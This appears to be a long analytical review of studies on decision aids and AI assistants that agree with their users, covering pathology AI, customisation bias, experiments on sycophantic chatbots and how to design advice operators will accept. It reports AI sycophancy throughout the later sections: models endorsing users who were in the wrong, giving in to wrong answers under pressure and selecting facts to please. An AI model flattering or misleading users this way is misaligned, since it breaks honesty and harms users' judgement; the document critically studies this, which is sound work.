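### Whether pathologists give extra weight to advice that agrees

Rosbach and colleagues examined whether people making estimates on a scale give advice more weight when it is close to what they already think. The participants were 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an estimate from a real AI model that was very accurate on about half of them. In each round they judged half the images under a ten-second countdown.

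The first analysis covered 216 cases in which the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five percentage points. For each additional point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was on average about 0.6 points further from the AI's (slope 0.61).

This slope does not require any preference for agreement. Suppose a pathologist always gives the AI the same weight, w:

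final = first + w × (AI − first)

Subtracting the AI's estimate from both sides gives

final − AI = (1 − w) × (first − AI)

The slope is 1 − w, so someone who always gives the AI a weight of 0.39 produces a slope of 0.61. If the AI is 10 points away, she ends 6.1 points from it, and if it is 30 points away, she ends 18.3 points from it. She ends closer to agreeing advice only because she started closer. (As the paper defines the two distances, this slope would be negative. It reports a positive one, so the researchers presumably reversed one of the differences.)

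Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a second analysis to deal with it. They took cases in which both the first and the final estimate were off by more than five points, and split them by whether the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the first. They then estimated how much weight each of the two estimates had in the final one:

| | AI close to first estimate (78 cases) | AI far from first estimate (139 cases) |
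|---|---|---|
| Weight on the AI's estimate (standard error) | 0.60 (0.17) | 0.43 (0.06) |
| Weight on the first estimate (standard error) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.47 (0.05) |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

A constant weight would give the same figures in both columns, so this is the right kind of test. The researchers conclude from the difference that confirmation bias was at work, but they do not report a test of whether 0.60 and 0.43 differ by more than chance. The standard errors suggest that the two figures do not, since the difference is 0.17 and its standard error is about 0.18 if we treat the two sets of cases as separate samples. The weights in the first column are imprecise partly because the two estimates there are so close together that it is hard to tell which one the pathologist followed.

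The selection of cases creates a second problem. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a pathologist first estimates 70% and the AI estimates 40%. If she adopts the AI's estimate, her final answer is right and the case drops out of the analysis. If she moves only halfway, to 55%, it stays in. The analysis therefore loses some of the cases in which the AI's estimate was far from the person's and the person followed it most. This cannot happen in the other column, because the researchers kept only cases there in which the AI was also wrong, so adopting its estimate still leaves an error. The selection alone could make agreeing advice appear more influential.

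The researchers analyzed only errors because false confirmation requires an error. That restriction makes sense for counting such errors, but it doesn't make the two weights comparable. A useful check in their appendix uses all 560 aided estimates. The slope was 0.52 when the final estimate was within 5 points of the truth, 0.64 when it was 5 to 12 points off, and 0.49 when it was more than 12 points off. The pattern was about as strong when pathologists ended up close to the truth as when they were badly wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it reflects false confirmation.

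A third possibility is that the pathologist and the AI gave similar wrong estimates on images that looked easier than others but were misleading. This could explain the higher confidence, and the paper does not rule it out. The statistical models account for differences between pathologists but not between images. The researchers also compared only the confidence ratings from the second round. The pathologists had rated their confidence in the first round too, so the researchers could have reported how much it changed once the AI's estimate appeared.

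The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56 with the countdown. Pathologists also relied more on the AI, averaging 0.55 with the countdown and 0.49 without it on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers suggest that hurried people defer to the AI whether or not it agrees with them. A simpler explanation, based on the formula above, is that the constant weight on the AI rose from 0.35 to 0.44, which would produce the same fall in the slope. Both results may therefore measure the same effect. Westin's controllers also accepted more advice in busy traffic.

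People may well favour advice close to their own view, but the pathology study does not establish that they do. In the published abstract, Rosbach and colleagues write that AI "fuels" confirmation bias, but the earlier version's "may fuel" fits the evidence better. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that earlier studies often found that people discount distant advice, although in one of them clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates despite strong disagreement. A stronger test than the pathology study would randomly place the AI's estimate either 5 or 25 points from each first estimate, add an unaided second round, and analyse every case regardless of the final error.

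### When researchers decide at random whether the advice agrees

*What's the Difference?* reports an experiment that assigned agreement at random. Its 81 participants read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice assistant then confirmed their choice in half of the cases and contradicted it in the other half, after which they decided again. Because agreement was random, the results cannot be explained by the assistant agreeing more often on easier cases.

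Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the assistant contradicted it and in 1.2% when the assistant confirmed it. Their average confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42 when the assistant agreed, but fell only from 4.42 to 4.34 when it disagreed. They took an estimated 2.6 seconds to make their final decision after agreement and 4.7 seconds after disagreement. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a human-like voice would strengthen these effects compared with a machine-like one. The human-like voice made no measurable difference to them, although participants found it warmer and more trustworthy.

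The researchers accept that simple deference to the assistant could explain the change rates. They argue for confirmation bias mainly because confidence rose much more after agreement than it fell after disagreement. But unbiased people can produce the same pattern. For example, someone might be 60% sure of one of three diagnoses, consider the other two equally likely and believe that the assistant is right nine times in ten. If it agrees with her, she should become 96% sure. If it disagrees, she should switch to its diagnosis and be 82% sure, so her confidence should rise then too. Someone who thinks the assistant is worthless should keep both her diagnosis and her confidence. A mixture of such people would show a large rise in confidence after agreement and little change after disagreement.

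The detailed results look like such a mixture. Among participants whom the assistant contradicted, those who switched became slightly more confident (by 0.24 points), and those who kept their diagnosis became slightly less confident (by 0.36). The researchers also compared only the cases in which people kept their first diagnosis, and the gap in confidence remained. But this comparison loses the benefit of random assignment, because almost everyone keeps a diagnosis that the assistant confirms, while those who keep one that it contradicts are probably the people who think least of the assistant.

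To settle the question, the researchers would have needed to know both how accurate the assistant was and how accurate people thought it was. They did not score the diagnoses for accuracy, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra confidence went to wrong answers. There was also no unaided group, and some of the rise might have occurred on any second look at the case. Most participants were under 35, and they judged invented patients, not their own symptoms. The experiment does clearly show that confidence rose by almost a full point on a seven-point scale after an assistant that knew nothing more about the case repeated participants' own answers.

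Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, studied mental health professionals and psychology students who made a diagnosis and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI. Participants trusted the recommendation more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their own diagnosis. This could be bias, but a psychologist who has just made a diagnosis has little reason to reject a recommendation that agrees with it. The more informative result is that participants who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own view. A trial that scores outcomes could test whether these participants really are more accurate, and so whether their scepticism helps.

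Trust ratings cannot replace those outcomes. *Annie, Are You Okay?* cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

### When operators set the system's parameters

An operator can also make a system match her by choosing its settings, as our controller does when she enters a ten-mile margin. Solomon (2015), in *Decision Biases in User Agreement with Intelligent Decision Aids*, tested whether choosing the settings makes people more willing to follow a system's advice, an effect he calls customisation bias.

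In his main experiment, 168 people used a system that recommended a predicted score for each of 12 past baseball games. One group chose which statistics, such as home runs, the system should emphasise. The other group saw settings that an earlier participant with similar opinions had chosen. The settings had no effect, and everyone received the same recommendations, which gave the exact score in eight games and the wrong winner in four.

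People who had chosen the settings agreed with the recommended winner about 7 percentage points more often, whether the recommendation was good or bad. They felt more in control and considered the recommendations more important to their decisions. But before they saw each recommendation, their expectations of the system's performance were no higher than the other group's. Solomon had thought higher expectations would explain the effect, and the experiment did not establish its cause.

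The extra agreement did not significantly change their scores. The advice was right in eight of the 12 games, so seven percentage points more agreement means about 0.56 more correct picks from the good recommendations and 0.28 more wrong picks from the four bad ones. The net gain is about a quarter of a game in 12, too little to detect in a study of this size. With a worse system, the same tendency to agree would lower scores. The bias would do our controller the most harm when the margin she entered is the mistake.

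Solomon also found that people agreed more when the recommended winner was stronger in the emphasised statistics. The effect was about as large among people who had not chosen the settings, so he abandoned an explanation he had suggested in earlier work, that users pick settings to support a hunch and then take the result as confirmation. People may trust a system more when its output seems to follow from its settings.

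Solomon could not assign people to the two groups at random, because the second group needed the first group's settings and had to go after it. The procedure above would have avoided this weakness. He found no meaningful differences between the groups in background or attitudes, which makes it less serious.

A later experiment used a system that recommended forms of exercise, and this time the settings changed the recommendations. Again, people who chose the settings agreed more with recommendations of similar quality. So did people who felt they understood how the system worked, regardless of how good its advice was. Better recommendations went with better decisions, but this does not prove that the system helped, because Solomon also included people who decided without it, and they did just as well.

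Control over a system may also affect what people learn. Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) ran two experiments with 1,055 people in all for *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*. In one, a recommender helped people pick films. In the other, an automated adviser helped them play a game about splitting restaurant bills. Being able to adjust the system lowered people's scores on a later test of what they knew about films or the game, by about half a standard deviation in the film experiment.

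This matters for an operator who may have to work without the system, or who has to notice when it is wrong. A trial can check for it by ending with a round in which every group decides without advice. If the operators who used the advisor do worse in that round than the unaided group, the assessor should count that against any gain they made with it.

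## Judging conversational assistants that agree with their users

A conversational assistant is harder to assess than an advisor that proposes one turn per conflict, because its answer depends on how the user asks and it supplies arguments and facts along with any recommendation. It can therefore flatter a user and still tell her something she did not know. Results from experiments published in 2026 differ on which effect is larger.

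### How a language model comes to agree

Much of the agreement comes from training on human approval. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If people choose agreeable answers even slightly more often, the reward model scores such answers higher, and training makes the language model more agreeable. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises evidence from Sharma and colleagues that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made answers more agreeable but less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had become too flattering to be reliable.

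Researchers disagree about whether this can be fixed. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data will help, because people comparing answers cannot separate quality from agreement. That seems too strong for questions with known answers, which raters can look up. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes changing the training to stop agreement from rising while keeping the model otherwise as close as possible to what ordinary training would produce. The tendency is still widespread. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's stated leaning than against it. They found no significant trend in either direction since 2024.

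The second cause is the leaning in the prompt. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite a study by Wang and colleagues in which users added a sentence such as "I believe the answer is X". When the belief was wrong, models from seven families still agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini opinion questions with two possible answers, and on one set it chose the user's stated view 71.7% of the time. A model that ignored the user would match by luck in about half the cases. If it copies the user in a share c of cases and otherwise ignores her, then

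c + (1 − c) × 0.5 = 0.717

which makes c about 0.43. That is close to the advisor in the earlier example that copied the controller half the time, whose agreement justified only five percentage points of extra confidence.

Stored information about the user can have a similar effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 students. They then asked five models for advice on other people's personal conflicts, with and without this material, and checked whether the replies found any fault with the person asking. A short memory profile of the student raised agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference to GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, so memory does not always raise agreement. In Llama 4 Scout, agreement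 rose by 15% even when the added conversation was synthetic, which suggests that a long conversation can raise agreement even without information about the user.

The researchers also tested political explanations with two of the models. The explanations moved towards a student's views only where the model could infer those views correctly. An assistant with a good memory can thus become something like a personal model without anyone intending to train one.

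### Why agreeable examples teach nothing on average

Batista and Griffiths asked what happens when a perfectly rational person consults an agreeable assistant without knowing it is agreeable. Suppose she wants to know which of two rules, A or B, holds in the world. On the evidence so far, she gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%, and she names one of them to the assistant with those same probabilities. The assistant replies with an example drawn from the rule she named, which she mistakes for one drawn from the world.

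Say that there are two types of example, x and y. Rule A produces x 80% of the time and y 20% of the time, and rule B does the reverse. (The numbers are invented.) If she sees an x, her belief in A should rise to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 = 0.86

If she sees a y, it should fall to 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.27.

She sees an x if she named A and A produced it (0.6 × 0.8), or if she named B and B produced it (0.4 × 0.2). The chance of an x is therefore 0.56, the same number that she has just divided by. The chance of a y is 0.44, so her average belief in A after the example is

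0.56 × (0.48 / 0.56) + 0.44 × (0.12 / 0.44) = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

This is where she started. The same cancellation works for any number of rules. Write p(h) for her belief in rule h before the example, and p(d|h) for the chance that rule h produces example d. Her average belief in h afterwards is

Σ_d [p(d|h) p(h) / Σ_h′ p(d|h′) p(h′)] × [Σ_h* p(d|h*) p(h*)] = Σ_d p(d|h) p(h) = p(h)

The first bracket is her new belief after seeing d. The second is the chance that the assistant shows her d, averaged over the rules h* that she might name. The sum in the second bracket is also the denominator of the first, so the two cancel. This leaves p(h) times the chances of all the examples that rule h can produce. Those chances add up to 1, so her average belief is still p(h). The next round starts from the same average, so further rounds do not change it either.

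Each user still has the impression of learning something. Those who named A see an x 80% of the time, and their belief in A rises on average from 60% to 74%. Those who named B mostly see y, and their belief in B rises from 40% to 61%. These changes cancel out, so the average belief in A across all users stays at 60%. If they all keep naming the same rule, 60% of them will end up almost certain of A and 40% almost certain of B, whichever rule is true. If the examples had come from the world and B were true, the average belief in A would have fallen to 39% after one example, and nearly everyone would eventually have settled on B.

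The result that average belief stays exactly the same depends on people naming each rule with a probability equal to their belief in it. If everyone named the likelier rule, the average belief in A would rise to 74% after one example, even if A were false. The proof does not require confirmation bias. The user's only mistake is about where the examples come from. A controller makes the same mistake when she treats advice that repeats her own habits as a second opinion.

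### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Everyone saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "goes up by two". In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and then an assistant based on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

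The assistant chose its sequences differently for each group. In the first three conditions below, all the sequences fitted the true rule. For someone who guessed "goes up by two", a confirming example might be 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14. The random sequences came from a fixed list, regardless of the guess.

| Examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
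| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by the unmodified model | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In a fifth group the assistant had instructions to validate people enthusiastically, and 11.8% of them found the rule.

Users of the unmodified model became more confident, although about 19 in 20 of them were wrong. Confidence fell sharply in the random group, and this was mostly justified, because a sequence that breaks the rule someone has in mind is a good reason to doubt that rule. Users shown random sequences also did better than those shown disconfirming ones, perhaps because a random sequence could rule out several guesses at once. A disconfirming sequence such as 2-8-14 contradicts "goes up by two" but still fits "increasing even numbers." If that explains the difference, an assistant that chooses evidence without regard to the user's beliefs is a better remedy than one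 that merely contradicts her.

Every group had an AI, so the experiment cannot show that people would have done better without one. People working alone might have done as badly as those with the unmodified model, since Wason's original participants chose their own test sequences and mostly picked ones that fitted their guess.

Dropout was higher in the random group, where 16.1% of people never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. Those who left may have been the most confused. But even if a sixth of the random group left and all of them would have failed, about 25% of the group would still have found the rule, so dropout does not explain the gap in discovery. It could have affected the average change in confidence more.

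Discovery rates were 8.4% with confirming examples and 14.1% with disconfirming ones. This difference was one of the main predictions, but it was not statistically significant. The researchers also call the unmodified model statistically equivalent to the confirming one, but their test counted any difference of less than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, a wide margin when both rates are below 10%. The firm result is the difference between the unmodified model and random examples.

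### An agreeable assistant that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the larger experiment and, unlike the rule-discovery study, included a condition with no chat. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to dividing money with a stranger. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary assistant, or a chat with an assistant instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes.

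The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, in that 62% of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. If people had taken these arguments at face value, those leaning towards a high number should have gone higher and those leaning towards a low number should have gone lower. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% predicted that the two sides would move apart.

The chat moved the two sides closer together. People who leaned high chose numbers 0.11 standard deviations lower after the chat than without it, and people who leaned low chose numbers 0.10 higher. The combined shift of 0.22 closed about a fifth of the gap between them. On tasks with a right answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. When the tasks were analyzed separately, ten showed at least marginally significant convergence and one, which asked how much people would pay for coffee, showed at least marginally significant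 divergence.

With the more flattering assistant, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and the convergence shrank to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Sycophancy therefore cancelled the benefit of the chat, but it did not leave people further apart than if they had decided alone.

Convergence alone doesn't show that choices improved, because if the best choice is an extreme one, people on that side do worse by moving to the middle. Most of the 30 tasks have no right answer to check against, yet people also became more confident on these subjective tasks. The main evidence of benefit is a small gain in accuracy on the objective tasks.

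The control group went straight to its decision, so some of the effect could come from the chat group's three extra minutes of thought. Conlon and Schwardmann found no link between chat length and convergence, but nearly all chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, so there was little variation to learn from. A group that reconsidered the question alone for three minutes would have shown whether the extra thought contributed to the effect.

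### Discounting the flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain the result with a model in which users expect some flattery and correct for it. Suppose two people are deciding how much of $100 to invest. One is inclined to invest $60 and the other $20. The assistant's information supports investing $40, but it shifts its advice by $10 towards the view of whoever is asking, so it tells the first person $50 and the second $30. If both know about the shift, they can work out that the real advice is $40. If each then moves halfway towards it, they choose $50 and $30, and the gap between them falls from $40 to $20.

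Suppose the assistant shades its advice by $20 while the users still expect $10. It repeats their own figures, $60 and $20. They correct the advice to $50 and $30, move halfway towards it, and end up at $55 and $25. The gap between them narrows to $30, so they still converge, but less than before. The result is the same for naive users who expect no shading from an assistant that shades by $10.

This account fits the finding that convergence was weaker with the more flattering assistant. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than the rest, since they should know better what to expect. But frequent users may instead be better at getting useful answers. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure how much flattery people expected.

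The account is also limited for matching advisors, because users can correct for flattery only if the advice contains independent information. An assistant that repeats $60 and $20 because it has no other information gives them nothing to recover. If they correct its advice anyway, they move towards a figure that nobody has any reason to believe.

Other evidence suggests that many people do not discount a chatbot's flattery much. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people on topics such as gun control and abortion. As Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, some people talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their views, others talked to one that questioned them, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The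 validating chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones did the opposite. People tended to see the validating chatbots as unbiased and the questioning ones as highly biased, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were correcting for flattery.

The first two experiments also included an ordinary chatbot without special instructions. Conlon and Schwardmann note that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on attitudes from these standard models. The results of the two sets of experiments are therefore more similar than they first appear. In both, an ordinary assistant did not push people towards extremes, and an assistant given extra instructions to agree had worse effects.

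### What people approve of

The questioning chatbots in those experiments paid a price in people's opinion of them. Naveed and Fain measured this price. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy before agreement, one asked for gentle support, one asked it to agree even at the expense of facts, and the baseline had no such instructions. On ordinary knowledge questions all four got 53–54% right. In a second test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, and the results were very different:

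| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Average respect rating, 1 to 5 | Discussions that lowered the user's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be accurate | 81.9% | 3.66 | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | – | 3.6% |
| Gently supportive | 44.7% | – | 7.0% |
| Told to agree | 8.7% | 4.47 | 9.7% |

The respect and confidence figures come from 200 people who discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. Dashes mark averages missing from the main text, which gives adjusted differences instead. By that measure, the accurate version scored about 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than each of the others. It also scored lower on satisfaction than every other version and lower on trust than the baseline. The two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline on any of these ratings.

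People changed their opinion ratings about equally often with all four versions. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails with the assistants' feedback, and the final quality did not differ significantly either. The exercise was easy, however, so the accurate version had little room to produce better emails.

These results do not show that people like wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy on one set of questions and approval on another. Their instructions also changed the assistant's tone along with its willingness to disagree, so a polite assistant that disagreed might have scored better. The study does show that a buyer could not have identified the version that gave in to almost every wrong answer from an ordinary accuracy test or a satisfaction survey.

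Taken together, the experiments suggest that people prefer some agreement to none but do not always want more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more flattering assistant slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

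### Conflicts with other people

The most worrying results concern personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with people on 2,000 posts from an internet forum. The forum's community had decided that the writer of each post was in the wrong, but the models endorsed what the writer had done in 51% of cases on average.

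They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-round chat, with either a sycophantic assistant or one that disapproved of what they had done. Those with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. In the other two experiments, which used invented dilemmas, the effects on how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship were larger. Telling people that the advice came from an AI, not another person, lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its effect on how right they felt.

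These effects are hard to interpret because nobody in the experiments talked to a neutral assistant or decided without an assistant. The sycophantic assistant could have made people more self-righteous, the disapproving one could have made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral answers as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues did include a neutral assistant in a separate study of 1,099 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not lead people to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blaming the other person is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that much of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving assistant. If so, the gap is partly evidence that an assistant can persuade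 people to apologise. That would be a good thing in the invented dilemmas, where the forum had judged the user to be wrong, but nobody can say whether it would be in a real conflict, where the assistant hears only one side.

### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once the comparisons are set side by side:

| Study | Sycophantic or ordinary assistant compared with | Result |
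|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Random examples | Far fewer people found the rule |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chat | Opposite leanings moved closer together |
| Rathje and colleagues | A chat about pets | Views became more extreme with added instructions to validate |
| Cheng and colleagues | An assistant that disapproved | People felt more in the right |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral assistant | No significant difference in certainty over three weeks |

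The results of the first two studies could both be true of the same assistant, because an ordinary assistant can be better than nothing and much worse than an independent source. Which result matters depends on what the buyer would do otherwise. If a doctor would otherwise decide alone, the buyer should compare the assistant with no chat. If the assistant would replace a colleague's second opinion, the buyer should compare it with the colleague.

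The assistants also differed in what they could contribute. In the rule-discovery task, the assistant offered only sequences, and choosing them to suit the user's guess removed most of their value. In the decision tasks, the assistant could explain a tax schedule or point out an overlooked risk, and 38% of its arguments went against the user. Convergence was larger in conversations where it stated more facts. But in the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, one-sided facts were the main reason that views became more extreme, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. An assistant that says only true things can therefore mislead users if it selects those things to please them.

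The number of exchanges may also matter. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated rational users who stated a view in each of 100 rounds and received a piece of evidence in reply. With a chatbot that always flattered and could invent its evidence, half the users became at least 99% sure of a falsehood. Even a chatbot that flattered in one round out of ten produced more such cases than an impartial one. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and telling users that it might be sycophantic each made these cases rarer, but neither eliminated them. This challenges the discounting account, because these users allowed for flattery as well as possible and some still became convinced of a falsehood. The two results are compatible, because Conlon and Schwardmann measured an average over short chats, which could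 miss a few people who drift far from the truth in long ones.

Evidence on real long-term use is more reassuring about users' judgement than about their habits. Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 people either discuss personal matters with an assistant every other day for three weeks or use no assistant. Users of the sycophantic version were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. But they came to favour the assistant for advice nearly as much as friends and family, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The assistants kept no memory between conversations, so one that remembers its user could have stronger effects.

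Agreement may do less harm where users can check the answer, but the evidence for this is weak. A person can verify a tax estimate, whereas nothing in the rule-discovery task told people whether their guess was right, and someone who asks about a quarrel may never find out how a fair observer would see it. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found about as much convergence on subjective tasks as on objective ones. Being able to check an answer also helps only if people do it, and agreement gives them less reason to.

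### What to ask of a particular assistant

Findings about assistants in general are a poor guide to any one product, because models, instructions and memory settings differ. To test how much a product's answers depend on the user, an assessor can start by asking it about a set of realistic cases with two options, twice per case, stating a leaning towards a different option each time. For our controller, the two messages would differ only in whether she says she is inclined to turn A to the left or to the right. Suppose the assistant recommends the right turn in 80% of cases when she leans right and in 30% when she leans left. If it sometimes copies her and otherwise bases its answer only on the traffic, then it copies her in 50% of cases, the difference between the two rates.

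A third version of each message, which leaves out the user's leaning, shows how accurate the assistant is without an opinion to agree with. If it is much more accurate on this version, operators should ask their question before giving their own opinion. The assessor should repeat the test with the product's memory switched on and filled with a typical user's history, because the model may infer the user's leaning from that history.

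The assessor should also insist on a wrong answer for several turns and record how often the assistant gives in, because the versions in Naveed and Fain's test looked alike until someone argued with them. The assistant should still change its answer when the user offers a good reason. Instructions to put accuracy first can help but may not be enough. When GPT-5.4-mini was given first one person's account of a personal conflict and then the other's, it sided with both in 25% of cases without such instructions and 19% with them.

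The assessor should then look at what the assistant contributes besides its verdict. She can list the considerations that bear on each case, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, and count how many the assistant raises for and against the user's leaning. The split need not always be even, since a good decision deserves more support than a bad one. But it is a warning sign if the assistant raises different considerations when only the user's leaning changes. For example, if it tells the controller about aircraft C when she leans left but not when she leans right, it is withholding the one fact she needs.

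Only a trial with real users can show whether they discount an assistant's agreement. The trial needs an unaided group and cases sorted by the user's first judgement, as described earlier. The cases where the user starts out wrong deserve the closest attention.

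## Choosing a better suggestion that the operator will still use

An advisor that proposes something better than the operator's usual choice helps only when she acts on it. A designer therefore has to consider how much a suggestion would improve the outcome and how likely the operator is to use it:

expected gain = probability of use × improvement if used

Suppose an advisor can propose three ways around a conflict, and the designer measures savings in units of fuel against the controller's usual solution. (The figures are invented.)

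| Suggestion | Saving if used | Probability of use | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best route | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Compromise | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Copy of her usual route | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The compromise saves the most on average, and the copy saves nothing even though she always accepts it. The best route would save more than the compromise if she used it more than 48% of the time. The designer should also try other compromises, since one that saves 8 units and that she uses 65% of the time would save 5.2 units on average.

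The ranking can change as operators gain experience. If use of the best route rises by eight percentage points a month while use of the compromise stays at 80%, the best route gains 4.0 units per conflict in the first month, then 4.8, 5.6 and 6.4. Its running total equals the compromise's after three months and is higher after four. A choice based on a one-month trial would have favoured the compromise, and the controllers would never have got used to the best route. Use can also fall, for example if the first few attempts go badly.

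Multiplying the average saving by the average rate of use can also mislead. Suppose the best route saves 14 units in half of the conflicts and 6 in the other half, for an average of 10. If the controller uses it in 10% of the first kind and 70% of the second, her overall rate is 40%. Multiplying the averages gives an expected gain of 4, but the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.1 × 14 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 6 = 2.8. This is a realistic worry because the largest savings will often come from the suggestions that look strangest to her.

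### Estimating use from data

Designers are poor at guessing how often people will use a suggestion. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, found adoption so hard to predict that they chose their advice by how much it would help if people followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) note in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that compliance cannot be observed where advice and habit coincide. A vendor therefore can't use a matching advisor's records to predict how operators would respond to a different suggestion.

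The safest method is a pilot that assigns suggestions at random and compares the outcomes of all cases, including those where operators refused the suggestion. This measures the expected gain directly. A separate monthly record of how often operators use the suggestions shows whether use is still rising.

A company with records of past refusals can predict future ones. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study by Sun and colleagues in the warehouses of the retailer Alibaba, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. The researchers changed the recommendations that workers were more likely than not to overrule. Overruling fell by 19.3%. Packing time, which matters more because it measures the outcome, fell by 4.5%.

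Operators are sometimes right to refuse a suggestion. The same paper cites a field experiment in which shop merchants overrode a decision tool 71% of the time. The overrides lowered profitability by 5.8% on average, but raised it for products with growing sales, where the tool had little history to learn from. A designer who increases use of a tool in every case would lose those corrections.

### Letting the operator set one parameter

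The MAHALO researchers proposed letting the controller set the separation margin while the system optimises the rest. Other features are less suitable for a general setting. For instance, Cocchioni and colleagues note that the choice of which aircraft to turn seems to matter to some controllers and not to others.

If our controller enters her usual ten miles, the system will keep the two miles the assessors considered unnecessary. A designer can limit the damage by restricting the range, say to between seven and ten miles, and by telling her how much is lost with each extra mile in an average week.

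A blended model goes further and moves the parameter partway towards the optimum. With equal weight on her ten miles and the assessors' eight, it would aim for nine. Blending works for quantities like margins but not for every part of a solution. Averaging a 20-degree left turn and a 20-degree right turn gives no turn, which leaves the aircraft in conflict. For choices like direction, the system has to score complete solutions, with some credit for closeness to her habit, and pick one.

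The operator can also adjust the advice after it arrives, as MAHALO's controllers could. Cocchioni and colleagues believe this freedom is worth the slight loss when someone makes an optimal solution suboptimal, though they did not measure that loss. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite some support for the idea in work by Dietvorst and colleagues, who made people more willing to rely on an algorithm by giving them some control over its output. But in Solomon's baseball experiment, people who had chosen the settings agreed more with both good and bad recommendations, so the extra acceptance is not always a benefit.

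### Searching near the operator's habit

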